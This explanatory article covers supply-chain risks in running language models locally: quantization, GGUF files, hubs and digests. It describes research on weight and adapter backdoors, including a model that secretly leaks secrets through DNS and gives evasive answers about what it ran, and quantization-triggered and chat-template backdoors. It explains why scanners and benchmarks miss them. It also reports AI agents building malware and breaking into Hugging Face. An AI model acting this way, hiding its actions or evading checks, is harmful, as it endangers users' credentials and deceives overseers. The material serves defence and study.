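# Supply-chain risks in running language models locally: weight tampering, storage-format changes and dependency pinning

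## What lies between a model's publisher and the computer that runs it?

A language model that runs on its user's own machine consists of one or more large data files and a program that reads them, and the user normally makes neither. One organisation trains and releases the model, someone else often repackages it for smaller computers, and a website stores the result. Volunteers or companies write the program that loads it, using code libraries written by other people. Security engineers call this sequence of suppliers a supply chain. Any supplier can change what the user receives, on purpose or by mistake, and at several points nobody routinely checks for such changes.

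### From the training run to a laptop

The Chinese company Alibaba released the model Qwen3.8-27B in August 2026. It gained popularity faster than any earlier model on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, according to 凤凰网科技's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. Training produced its *weights*, about 27 billion numbers that determine what the model outputs. The weights are stored in named arrays called *tensors*, several hundred to a model. Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights. Publishers of such models usually share little else. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the full recipe for its training data, so outsiders cannot retrace how the weights were produced.

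Publishers mostly upload weights as *safetensors* files. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page describes the format as a short text header and raw numbers, with nothing executable. Hugging Face designed it to replace *pickle*, Python's own format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer carries out while loading it, so opening a stranger's pickled model can run any code the stranger put there. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* documentation advises against the format but notes that it is too common to disappear soon.

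At 16 bits per weight, Qwen3.8-27B takes up about 55 GB, more than most laptops can hold in memory. *Quantization* stores the weights with fewer bits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes the usual method. The quantizing program divides each tensor into small blocks, picks a scale for each block, and replaces each weight with a small whole number. Multiplying that number by the scale gives roughly the original weight. With a scale of 0.02, for example, a weight of 0.057 is stored as 3 and comes back as 0.06.

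Unsloth, a company that publishes many such conversions, offers Qwen3.8-27B as an 8-bit file and a 4-bit file, which *GGUF-Metadata Prediction of Single-Sequence llama.cpp Throughput Across Three Systems* (2026) lists at 29.0 GB and 17.6 GB. The 4-bit file averages about five bits per weight. Quantizers commonly keep some tensors at higher precision. The *PsyLite Technical Report* (2025) describes a scheme that uses four bits for most tensors and six for a few important ones. Whoever converts the model chooses which tensors get the extra bits.

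The result is a *GGUF* file. The makers of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers, introduced the format in August 2023, according to PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* entry. Under its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, a single file is meant to hold everything a program needs. Besides the tensors, the file contains descriptive metadata and a *tokenizer*, the vocabulary and rules for cutting text into the numbered pieces the model uses. It usually also contains a *chat template*, a small program that turns a conversation into the exact text the model reads. An attacker could edit this template too.

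Anyone can do the conversion, with a script or through a free online service at Hugging Face, and publishers often leave it to others. Google's own instructions for its Gemma models point users to a GGUF file from ggml-org, the account of the llama.cpp developers. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* listing showed 117,000 downloads for DeepSeek's original V4.1-Flash and 1.38 million for a research group's GGUF version. For a smaller model called flint, the figures were 14,000 and 178,000. The pattern doesn't hold for every model (the original Qwen3.8-27B had 7.5 million downloads), and download counts don't show how many people use a model. Still, for many models, people run a copy from someone other than the publisher.

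A *hub* is a site from which people download models, such as Hugging Face, which had about 3.2 million models in that October listing, or the Ollama library. Hubs identify a model by its owner and name, such as unsloth/Qwen3.8-27B-GGUF, and Ollama adds a *tag*, a readable label such as "latest". The owner can put new files under an old name or point a tag at different content. A *digest*, however, is tied to the content of a file. It is the fixed-length output of a hash function such as SHA-256, computed from the file itself, so changing even one byte changes the digest.

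On the laptop, a program called a *runtime* downloads the model into a local folder, loads it from there and generates text. Examples are llama.cpp, Ollama and vLLM, which is more common on servers. According to an older Ollama FAQ, each tag in Ollama is a small file, called the *manifest*, that lists the digests of the model's pieces.

According to the llama.cpp README, users can get the runtime through a package manager, as a Docker image, as a prebuilt program or as source code. In each case, the runtime uses other people's libraries, for instance to drive the graphics card or handle downloads. These libraries are the runtime's *dependencies*, and their code generally runs with the same permissions as the runtime.

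### Who can change what

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) describes a supply-chain attacker who can tamper with model files, tokenizers, software packages, plug-ins and tool descriptions. The table below shows who could do this at each link of a local installation.

| Link | Who can write to it | What they could change | What check normally happens |
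|---|---|---|---|
| Training and release | The publisher; anyone who takes over its account | Weights, tokenizer, chat template | The publisher's own tests; outsiders cannot repeat the training |
| Conversion and quantization | Whoever converts, often a third party | Any weight, the template, the stated source | None that users can count on |
| Hub | The repository's owner; the hub's staff; an intruder | The files, and what a name or tag points to | Scans for viruses and dangerous code |
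| Download | Whoever runs a proxy or mirror on the way | The bytes in transit | Encrypted connection; Ollama also compares digests |
| Local store | Any program or user with write access to the folder | Model files and manifests | The operating system's file permissions |
| Runtime | Its developers and packagers | How it reads the model; anything else the user's account can do | Depends on the route: a package manager's checksum, an installer's signature, or nothing |
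| Dependencies | The maintainers of each library | The same as the runtime | Whatever the package manager checks |

Conversion looks like the weakest step. When developers add a new model to llama.cpp, they have a routine for comparing the converted model's raw outputs with the original's, but third parties don't have to use it. GGUF has metadata fields for the source model and the name of the person who quantized it, but whoever writes the file fills them in, so they don't prove where the file came from.

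Hugging Face's scans look for malicious code rather than altered weights. The hub runs an antivirus program and lists the code that each pickle file would import. It also shows findings from the security firms Protect AI and JFrog, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026). A virus scanner is unlikely to flag a GGUF file whose weights have been changed but which contains no malicious code.

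The rows are also less independent than they look. The company behind llama.cpp and GGUF joined Hugging Face on 20 February 2026, as Willison (2026) reported in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*. One firm now houses a leading hub, the file format and a leading runtime. This probably helps with maintenance, but it also means that one break-in could reach several links in the supply chain. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an autonomous AI agent system.

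### Integrity, provenance and trustworthiness

People who ask whether a download is "the real one" may be asking about its *integrity* (whether it is exactly the file that a given party released), its *provenance* (who made it, and from what) or its *trustworthiness* (whether it behaves safely when used).

Suppose someone downloads Unsloth's 4-bit Qwen3.8-27B. Quantization has rewritten most of the weights, so the file differs from the one Alibaba released, and Alibaba's digests can't be used to verify it. The user can check that the file is the one Unsloth released by comparing its digest with one that Unsloth published, provided that the published digest reached the user by a route the attacker does not control. A *signature*, which is cryptographic proof that the holder of a certain key approved a certain digest, would be stronger evidence that the file came from Unsloth. Neither check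 establishes that Unsloth started from Alibaba's weights and converted them honestly, because, as Liu and Tsai point out, a dishonest converter can produce a valid signature for a file it has tampered with.

To settle that question, someone has to repeat the conversion and compare the results. Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198, from 61 publishers, contained usable model files. For 148 of them, the full-precision weights and any calibration data the quantizer had used were in principle available. None recorded the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings used for the quantizing program, and only 19 named the llama.cpp release.

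Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories by one converter. Using only the published descriptions, they could reproduce one. When they added the exact precision chosen for each tensor and one compiler setting, seven of the eight came out identical on a standard PC processor. Publishers could record this small amount of missing information, but until they do, most users have to trust the converter.

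Hugging Face lets uploaders sign their changes but warns that a signature guarantees a file's origin, not its safety. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models there in July 2026 that were labelled as having had their safeguards removed. A user can download an unaltered copy of one of these directly from its maker and still have a model that helps with cyberattacks. A file of unknown origin may be harmless, but the user has less evidence for judging it.

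### Accidents and attacks

Many changes to model files aren't malicious. Downloads stop partway, disks fail and converters make mistakes. Sometimes a file changes even though nobody has made a mistake.

Liu and Tsai quantized the same source file with the same llama.cpp release on two machines, one with an Apple chip and one with a standard PC processor. The outputs differed for three of the four quantization types they tried. On the Apple machine, the compiler had fused a multiplication and an addition into one step, which rounds once instead of twice. In close cases, this difference made the program choose a different scale for a block of weights, and therefore different codes for those weights. When they turned the fusing off, the outputs matched for all four types. In the one configuration where they measured the effect on quality, perplexity (a score for how badly a model predicts ordinary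 text) changed by 0.06%, which is within the noise.

Two untampered conversions of the same model can have different digests, so a mismatch between them is not by itself evidence of tampering. But a downloaded file should match the digest that its own converter published. If it doesn't, the sensible response is not to load it, whether the file was corrupted by accident or altered deliberately.

Comparing digests cannot reveal damage, accidental or deliberate, that happened before anyone computed the digest. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small quantized models, reports that some 2-bit builds are unusable and reach the public without warning. It recommends asking the model about 100 common words, or measuring its perplexity once. One broken build had a perplexity about 2,400 times that of the baseline, so a crude test can be enough. Such a test would also expose clumsy sabotage.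 It would probably not expose a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input, because an ordinary test is unlikely to contain the trigger.

### What running locally changes

A hosted service sends the customer's text to the provider's computers, while a local model can keep it on the customer's own machine. Ollama's *FAQ* says the company does not see prompts or data when a model runs locally, though its *Privacy Policy* says it may collect limited technical data such as the app's version and the number of requests. The *FAQ*'s assurance does not cover Ollama's cloud-hosted models, which receive prompts on a server. A setting turns the cloud features off.

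A local model file also stays the same until something on the user's computer overwrites it, whereas the provider of a hosted model can replace it without changing its name. However, the program that runs the local model may update itself. On macOS and Windows, for example, Ollama downloads its own updates automatically and applies them when the user restarts it.

A local model can also be used when a hosted service cannot. In *Be Ready Before the Attack*, Boudier (2026) recounts that Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the July break-in with leading models behind commercial interfaces, which did not work. He advises security teams to have their own model ready before an attack.

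When a model runs locally, the user has to check its files and updates. A hosting company has staff who can vet them before customers use the model, but a laptop owner has to vet them alone or use them unchecked. Hugging Face has a scanner, but warns in its documentation that "It is your responsibility as a user to check if something is safe".

Few developers seem to verify where a model came from. Nguyen and colleagues traced 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as vulnerable and found 3,757 of them (22.1%) named in at least one open-source project. A project may name a model without loading it, and a flag indicates a danger rather than a proven attack. The researchers also examined the recurring ways developers' code used these models and found no sign of a step that verified their origin.

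## How can the weights themselves be altered, and would anyone notice?

Anyone who can download a model's weights can also change them. The altered file can keep the format, size and tensor names of the original, and the model still loads and responds as usual. Most public knowledge of such changes comes from researchers' experiments, which range from retraining a whole model to altering 0.02% of its weights.

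### Training in a backdoor

The usual method is *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further on a fairly small set of new examples. To plant a backdoor, an attacker includes some examples with the trigger and a harmful answer, and others with no trigger and a normal answer. The model learns to give harmful answers when the trigger is present and normal answers otherwise.

In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models this way and called them sleeper agents. One wrote safe code unless the prompt gave a certain year, in which case it wrote code with security holes. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues recount in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) that several kinds of safety training failed to remove the backdoors, and one of them made the backdoors harder to detect. They also note that a publisher can pick up a backdoor unknowingly, because an attacker can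 plant poisoned pages on the web and wait for someone to train on them.

A trigger doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions one design that scatters pieces of the trigger across a conversation and another in which fine-tuning itself is the trigger. With the second design, a user would switch the backdoor on by fine-tuning the model on their own documents.

Attackers can also alter a model without retraining every weight. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, keeps each large weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A. The model then computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the shorter side of B and A (called the rank) is 32, B and A together hold about 262,000 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in W. People share these *adapters* on hubs as separate files, or merge them into the weights before uploading.

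### Editing one fact

An attacker who wants to change only one answer can make a much smaller edit. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security used a published editing technique to make GPT-J-6B, an open model, name Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the Moon. The edited model, PoisonGPT, answered other questions much as before. Mithril uploaded it to Hugging Face as a warning.

Later researchers used local edits to plant backdoors. *BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites two such methods, BadEdit and MEGen. Both alter a limited set of weights in the model's feed-forward layers, which behave somewhat like lookup tables, where each input pattern calls up a stored response.

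### A backdoor in six tensors

Fogel and colleagues, who work at Pillar Security and Fujitsu, wanted to know whether a backdoor could fit entirely inside one component of a model. They chose the memory table, which has only recently appeared in large open models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released on 26 August 2026, has 176 billion weights, about 51 billion of them in such a table. As the model processes text, it looks up short runs of that text in the table and adds the results to its computation.

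A few smaller tensors control that addition. In Engram, the DeepSeek design that Qwen's memory resembles, the added amount is roughly α·W·e, where e is the table entry, W is a learned matrix that transforms it, and α is a context-dependent gate between 0 and 1. An attacker can change what the memory contributes by changing W, without touching the table.

The team trained only the six tensors that do this work in Qwen. These hold 32.8 million weights, or 0.019% of the model. The goal was for a meaningless trigger string to make the model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The test requests came from two public collections, HarmBench and AdvBench, and the team trained a separate altered model for each. The table gives the share of requests that produced a genuinely harmful answer.

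| Model | Trigger in the prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original | Yes | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered | No | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered | Yes | 47.8% | 64.0% |

The attack worked about half the time, and the researchers had wrapped every request in wording designed to get past refusals. Without the trigger, the altered model was no more dangerous than the original. It also answered 84 of 100 ordinary factual questions correctly, against 87 for the original, a difference that could easily be chance. A second trigger did better on HarmBench, with 67.0%.

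To see how the backdoor worked, the team built a tiny model with 14.2 million weights and an Engram memory. The attack succeeded on 96.6% of inputs with the trigger and misfired on 0.1% of those without it. Success fell to 0.15% when the researchers kept the trigger but replaced the retrieved memory entries with clean ones, and to 0.32% when they closed the gates. The backdoor in the small model therefore depended on the memory, and a check that covered only the rest of the network would have missed it. The team did not repeat these interventions on Qwen.

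### An agent that leaks secrets

A chatbot with a backdoor can only produce bad text, but many people run models inside an *agent*, a program that lets the model use tools. The most powerful tool is a shell, which can run any command the user's account allows. In *Model-as-a-Trojan*, Haryati and Zychlinski (2026) built a model that misuses the shell.

The two researchers, from the software security company JFrog, trained a rank-32 adapter for Qwen3-8B on about 1,850 example conversations, which took roughly three hours on an Apple M2 Max, a laptop-class chip. When a shell is present at the start of a conversation, the altered model issues one command that reads a secret key from the agent's environment and sends it out disguised as DNS lookups. Restricted setups often leave DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, open because little works without it. After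 sending the key, the model answers the user's question without mentioning the command.

Haryati and Zychlinski tested five formats in which models and agents exchange tool calls, each under nine conditions. In all 45 combinations, the model did what they had trained it to do. It sent the secret out in 25 of them. In 15, the command failed quietly because the secret, the network or a needed program was missing. In the other five, the model had no shell and only chatted. The unaltered Qwen3-8B never tried anything similar in 24 comparison runs.

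The researchers wrote four system prompts that forbade startup routines or unrequested commands and tried each in all five formats, but the model still leaked the secret 20 times out of 20. When they asked it afterwards what it had run, its answers didn't address the question in any of the ten trials. In five of six formats, it also got the secret past a firewall that blocked everything except DNS. A DNS server that answered only for approved names did stop the leak.

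The demonstration is limited to one model at one size, one fake secret and six opening messages, and the backdoor fired in only two of nine conditions when the tool-call format was absent from the training data. However, Haryati and Zychlinski describe a similar demonstration by the security firm ProjectDiscovery, in which a model fine-tuned for under $50 caused a coding agent to send out its user's stored credentials whenever a trigger phrase appeared. This type of attack poses little risk to someone who only chats with a local model, but much more to someone who connects the same model to a shell on a machine full of passwords.

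### Harmless until quantized

Attackers can also hide changes to the weights by exploiting the rounding in quantization. With a scale of 0.02, for instance, every weight between 0.05 and 0.07 becomes the whole number 3. As long as the scale stays the same, an attacker can change weights within such ranges without changing the quantized model.

In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) built an attack that exploits the rounding in quantization. They first fine-tuned a model to misbehave, then worked out the range of values that would round to the same result for each weight. Finally, they trained the good behaviour back in while keeping every weight inside its range. The published model behaves well at full precision, but quantizing it restores the bad behaviour.

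They tested this attack on StarCoder-3b, a small programming model. In tests that invite certain security flaws, the original model wrote code without those flaws 70.5% of the time. The attacked version did so 82.6% of the time at full precision, which would have made it look safer than the original, but only 2.8% of the time after 8-bit quantization.

That attack needed a simple quantization method, in which the largest weight in each block sets the scale. GGUF's most popular types, the k-quants, instead search for the scale that minimizes error across the whole block. Changing one weight can affect how the others round, so an attacker can't compute exact ranges. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that approximate ranges were enough. They froze the weights that matter most for the scales, roughly a fifth of the total, and let each of the others move only between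 its original and quantized values. Most weights kept their quantized value.

Their results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B show that an ordinary test would reveal little. Q4_K_M is a common 4-bit GGUF type, HumanEval tests whether a model's code works, and MMLU tests general knowledge.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Code without security flaws | HumanEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, full precision | 71.5% | 37.9% | 65.9% |
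| Attacked, full precision | 99.9% | 39.1% | 65.7% |
| Attacked, Q4_K_M | 20.0% | 36.5% | 64.6% |

In another version of the attack, the quantized model mentioned a fast-food brand in 86.9% of its answers, compared with 0.6% at full precision. The attack could also target nine k-quant types at once with a single altered model, though the effect was weaker for most of them.

A volunteer can download a model, quantize it honestly and unknowingly upload a harmful GGUF file. Repeating the conversion would catch a dishonest converter, but Liu and Tsai point out that in this case it reproduces the same harmful file.

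Attackers can also exploit rounding through an adapter. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, left the base model untouched and trained an adapter to react to the small errors that quantization introduces. In one of their three test tasks, the adapter screens content for safety. It labels prohibited requests correctly on the full-precision model, but when the model is quantized it passes the ones the attacker has chosen. The attacker doesn't need to know which quantization method the victim will use. Li and colleagues recommend testing an adapter on both versions of the base model and comparing the decisions.

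Egashira and colleagues found one simple defence: adding a little random noise to the weights before quantizing them. In the GGUF experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 brought Qwen2.5-3B's code security back to normal without much harm to its abilities. For Llama-3.1-8B, 0.0001 was enough, and 0.001 made the model noticeably worse. Nobody has a rule for choosing the amount in advance, so each model needs its own trials.

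### Why scanners and benchmarks miss it

File scanners look for code, but none of the altered models above needs any code in its file. Even in the JFrog experiment, the harmful command doesn't exist until the model writes it as ordinary output. The safetensors format prevents code from running when the file is loaded, but it doesn't restrict what the model does afterwards.

A file scanner probably could not do better just by looking at the numbers, because a single weight has no readable meaning and legitimate fine-tuning also changes weights throughout the model. Li and colleagues report that the weight statistics of their malicious adapter stayed close to those of a harmless one.

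Benchmarks do run the model, but they almost never contain the trigger. Models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, small by current standards, allows about 3 × 10²² different triggers of five tokens. A benchmark with ten thousand questions won't include the right one by chance, and there are too many to test them all. Triggers that depend on the situation are also easy to miss, because people usually try out a downloaded model by chatting with it, and the JFrog model does nothing wrong in a chat without tools.

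Testing often misses quantization attacks because publishers and leaderboards test the full-precision model, while users run the 4-bit one. Benchmarking the 4-bit file wouldn't necessarily help, since the attacked Llama lost little more than a point on HumanEval and on MMLU. Checking the code the model writes for security flaws would have exposed the attack immediately, because no secret phrase is needed to trigger it, but someone would have to think of running that test. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) adds that such an attack works best when the bad behaviour resembles a model's ordinary weaknesses. Users may overlook that behaviour because they expect a compressed model to be a bit worse.

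Good scores are therefore weak evidence that a model is unaltered. Some of the attacked models scored higher than the originals. The JFrog model passed all 12 small chat and coding tasks, while the unaltered one passed 11. Haryati and Zychlinski also admit that their training checks at first approved a version whose backdoor worked only with certain prompts, because they had tested only prompts of that type. Defenders can also be misled by testing too narrow a range of prompts.

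### How well detection works

The best-documented attempt to find backdoors without knowing the trigger is a scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published in February 2026. It relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue from there, 510 times with different settings. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, trigger included. The scanner then collects the strings that recur in this output and places each one in front of a few ordinary questions. It looks for three signs:

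- The model processes the string almost separately from the question that follows.
- The output becomes unusually predictable.
- The answer differs sharply from the normal one.

Finally, it checks whether any of the ten best candidates changes the model's behaviour substantially. It doesn't need the exact trigger, since fragments often work. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

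The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (87.8%) that had learned to answer with one fixed sentence, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models with a backdoor for insecure code. Two earlier detection methods, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse on the same models.

These results are good, but the test conditions were favourable. The team had trained 45 of the 47 backdoored models itself, and none had more than 14 billion weights. Thirteen clean models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably, since a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still clear all 13 about 5% of the time. Hugging Face hosts some 3.2 million models, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly flag tens of thousands of them. The last step also requires some idea of what misbehaviour to look for. For insecure code, the team used a separate program that counts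 security flaws, but each other kind of harm would need a new measure.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) lists further gaps. The scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss triggers that a publisher inserted to identify its own model. The research did not cover models that handle images or sound. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that the scanner focuses on fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train a model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger, which would remove one of the weaknesses the scanner exploits. The scanner would probably also miss the JFrog model, whose trigger is the presence of a tool and has no fixed wording, and a quantization attack needs no trigger phrase.

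Triggers based on meaning are a problem for other methods too. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional franchise. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This tested the scanner's premise that a model's output reveals its trigger, not the whole scanner. The paper's own method, which compares the suspect model with a second model, made that one text stand out. In 2025 Qin, Hua and colleagues tried an easier version of the problem, in which the defender already knows the bad behaviour and looks for what triggers it. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

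Another approach is to read the trigger from the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) tested this on 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The method ranked a token from the trigger first in the entire vocabulary all 14 times. But when Khilar trained eight models to evade the method, it no longer ranked the right token first, although traces remained in the weights. Liu and Tsai found a similar limit when they compared suspect GGUF files with untampered conversions. Their statistics caught crude random tampering but missed a small targeted edit to the embedding, the tensor that turns tokens into numbers.

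Defenders can also monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity have detected sleeper agents about to misbehave with a score above 99%, where 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. For agents, checking the commands may be more practical. SilentCall, for example, is a backdoor that steals credentials after a certain date. Haryati and Zychlinski cite a monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs, so it can stop the theft without finding the backdoor. It caught every tested case of SilentCall, with a false-alarm rate of 1.73%.

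None of these methods can certify that a model is clean, so nobody can say how many models on public hubs contain a backdoor.

### What a hash can show

A digest can reveal edits that scanners and benchmarks miss, though it can't show whether the weights are good or bad. If an intruder alters six tensors in a published copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a user can detect the change by comparing the files' digests with the publisher's original values, without knowing anything about triggers. The same comparison would expose an adapter merged into the weights.

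Comparing digests detects tampering only if the reference digest was computed before the change. If the publisher planted the backdoor, or unknowingly trained on poisoned web pages, the official digest is that of the backdoored file and every later check will pass. Fogel and colleagues built a verifier that rejected their altered Qwen, but they say it can't detect a model that was already malicious when its publisher signed it. In a quantization attack, the full-precision file can match its publisher's digest and the GGUF file can match its converter's, but the GGUF model will still write insecure code.

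## What else in a model download can carry an attack?

Weights make up almost all of a model download's size, but a runtime also needs several much smaller parts to use them, including settings that describe the model's structure, a tokenizer and usually a chat template. Some models also come with their own Python code. An attacker can edit these parts with ordinary tools, without training anything or changing the weights.

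Where the parts sit depends on the format.

| Part | Safetensors download | GGUF download |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One or more safetensors files | Inside the GGUF file |
| Settings | A separate file, config.json | Inside the GGUF file |
| Tokenizer | A separate file, tokenizer.json | Inside the GGUF file |
| Chat template | A separate file, usually tokenizer_config.json or chat_template.jinja | Inside the GGUF file |
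| Python code | Separate files, for some models | Not used |

The safetensors format protects only the weights file. The tokenizer, template and settings are separate files in the same repository, so anyone who repackages the model can edit them without changing the safetensors file.

### Pickle files that run code

Some instructions in a pickle file call a Python function that the file names. An attacker can add an instruction that starts a malicious program and keep the ones that rebuild the model, so the model still works even though the user's computer has been infected.

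The added code can also attack the model itself. Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes Sleepy Pickle, a technique that alters a model in memory while it loads. The attacker doesn't have to publish a visibly malicious model, and the harmful pickle file doesn't have to contain a model.

The simplest defence is to use a format other than pickle. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default rejected most pickle instructions that aren't needed to rebuild tensors, but a user or program can turn this limit off.

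### Code that comes with the model

When a model has an unusual design, its publisher can put Python code for it in the repository. Two Hugging Face libraries, transformers (mainly for text models) and diffusers (for images, video and sound), can download and run that code. They are supposed to do this only if the user turns on a setting called trust_remote_code. Otherwise, according to *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026), loading should stop with an error that links to the code, so the user can read it before deciding. Once the setting is on, the code can do anything the user's account can do.

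JFrog documented an attack by this route on 24 November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), a new account published what looked like a fine-tuned version of a small Llama model. The files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. The model's config.json pointed to the attacker's Python code, so with trust_remote_code on, the program ran before the library read any weights. The attacker also hid the program in two pickle files and put another attack in the chat template.

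The program collected keys and passwords from the machine and uploaded them to the attacker's own repository on Hugging Face. A firewall that allows a server to fetch models from Hugging Face may well allow that upload too. ThreatRoundup therefore recommends letting such servers download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. The agent, ARTEX, ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and nobody has identified the person directing it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent's test run leaked its API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, by then renamed, published another model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no real victims.

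Current software would have blocked part of this attack. PyTorch's default limit stops the pickles, and transformers runs chat templates in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that keeps them from reaching the rest of the computer. Some servers run templates without a sandbox and remain exposed. The user's only protection against the Python code was leaving trust_remote_code off.

### Flaws that bypassed the setting

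That protection failed several times in 2026. The most widespread flaw, CVE-2026-4372, was in transformers. An attacker could name another repository in an internal field of config.json, and the library would download Python code from that repository and run it without a warning. OSV's advisory *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected.

Pluto Security, which found the flaw, gives a narrower range. Its *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* lists versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as vulnerable, and only where an add-on package called kernels is installed. The exposure lasted from 29 August 2025 to 4 March 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported Pluto's estimate that vulnerable versions were downloaded 232 million times in that period. The number of computers at risk was probably far smaller, since automated systems download the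 same package repeatedly and many installations lack the add-on.

Another transformers flaw involved LightGlue, a model that matches points between images. According to *CVE-2026-5241* in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, version 5.2.0 read trust_remote_code from the model's own config.json. An attacker could therefore turn the setting on for a user who had explicitly turned it off.

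Zaban and Shani of the security company Zafran traced the vulnerability in diffusers to a check in the wrong place. The library checked trust_remote_code while downloading a model, but decided which code to run in a later step that followed different rules. If the user hadn't asked for custom code, the later step converted the missing name to text and looked for a Python file with that text as its name. The earlier check ignored such a file, and Debian's *CVE-2026-44827* confirms that the library then ran it during an ordinary load.

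Zaban and Shani also found a timing flaw. The library fetched the settings file, checked it, and then fetched the rest of the repository in a separate request. An attacker who changed the settings in between could get unchecked code to run. The gap was about 0.3 seconds, so targeting a particular person would be very hard. But the owner of a popular repository could repeatedly change the settings and restore them, catching a few of the many people downloading it. In GCVE's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), the record for this flaw, the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists a proof of concept and rates the attack as not automatable.

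OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* covers three more variants with the same cause. In one, the library never reaches the check when the user loads a model from a local folder. Diffusers 0.38.0 closed all of these routes by moving the check to the point where the library loads code. Mascellino (2026), in *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, reports that this version was released on 1 May 2026 and that the library is downloaded about seven million times a month.

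A related weakness in the transformers library affects people who have agreed to run a repository's code. Some loading routes can fetch a newer version of the code than was current when loading began. The library prints a warning but runs the new code anyway. Zaban and Shani recommend pinning a specific revision of the repository so every request gets the same files.

People who only run GGUF files in llama.cpp aren't exposed to these flaws, because llama.cpp doesn't execute Python from the model's repository. Users of vLLM, which builds on transformers, have more reason to check their versions.

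Hugging Face's own systems had a similar weakness. Zaban and Shani recount that in the July 2026 break-in, a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads, and the intruder then moved on to several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been evaluating with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had changed any public models or packages.

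Some downloads also include scripts that format the model's input or clean up its output. In *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) split a hidden change between such a script and a settings file, so that it took effect only when both were present and matched. They tested the method with fifteen models, and inspecting one file alone was not enough to expose the change. The practical danger seems modest, because the change needs a secret key on the target machine, and anyone who runs a stranger's script is already letting that stranger run code on their machine.

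### Chat templates

Chat programs store a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role. *System* messages contain the operator's instructions, *user* messages come from the person, and *assistant* messages are the model's replies. The chat template joins the messages, with markers between them. Most templates are written in Jinja, a small programming language with loops and conditions. The runtime executes the template before every reply.

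An attacker can edit the chat template to insert another system message whenever the user's latest message contains a certain phrase. The chat window doesn't show the inserted text, and models learn in training to treat system messages as authoritative.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, February 2026), which shares some authors with BadEngram, reports a large test of this attack. It defines the attack in terms of T(m), the text that the original template produces from a conversation m. If the latest user message contains the trigger, the altered template puts the attacker's instruction p in front, producing p + T(m). Otherwise it produces T(m).

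Without the trigger, the model receives the same text as it would from the original template, so its answers don't change. A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, can slightly change ordinary answers. A benchmark that lacks the trigger therefore can't detect a template backdoor. The backdoor is also small, adding fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds.

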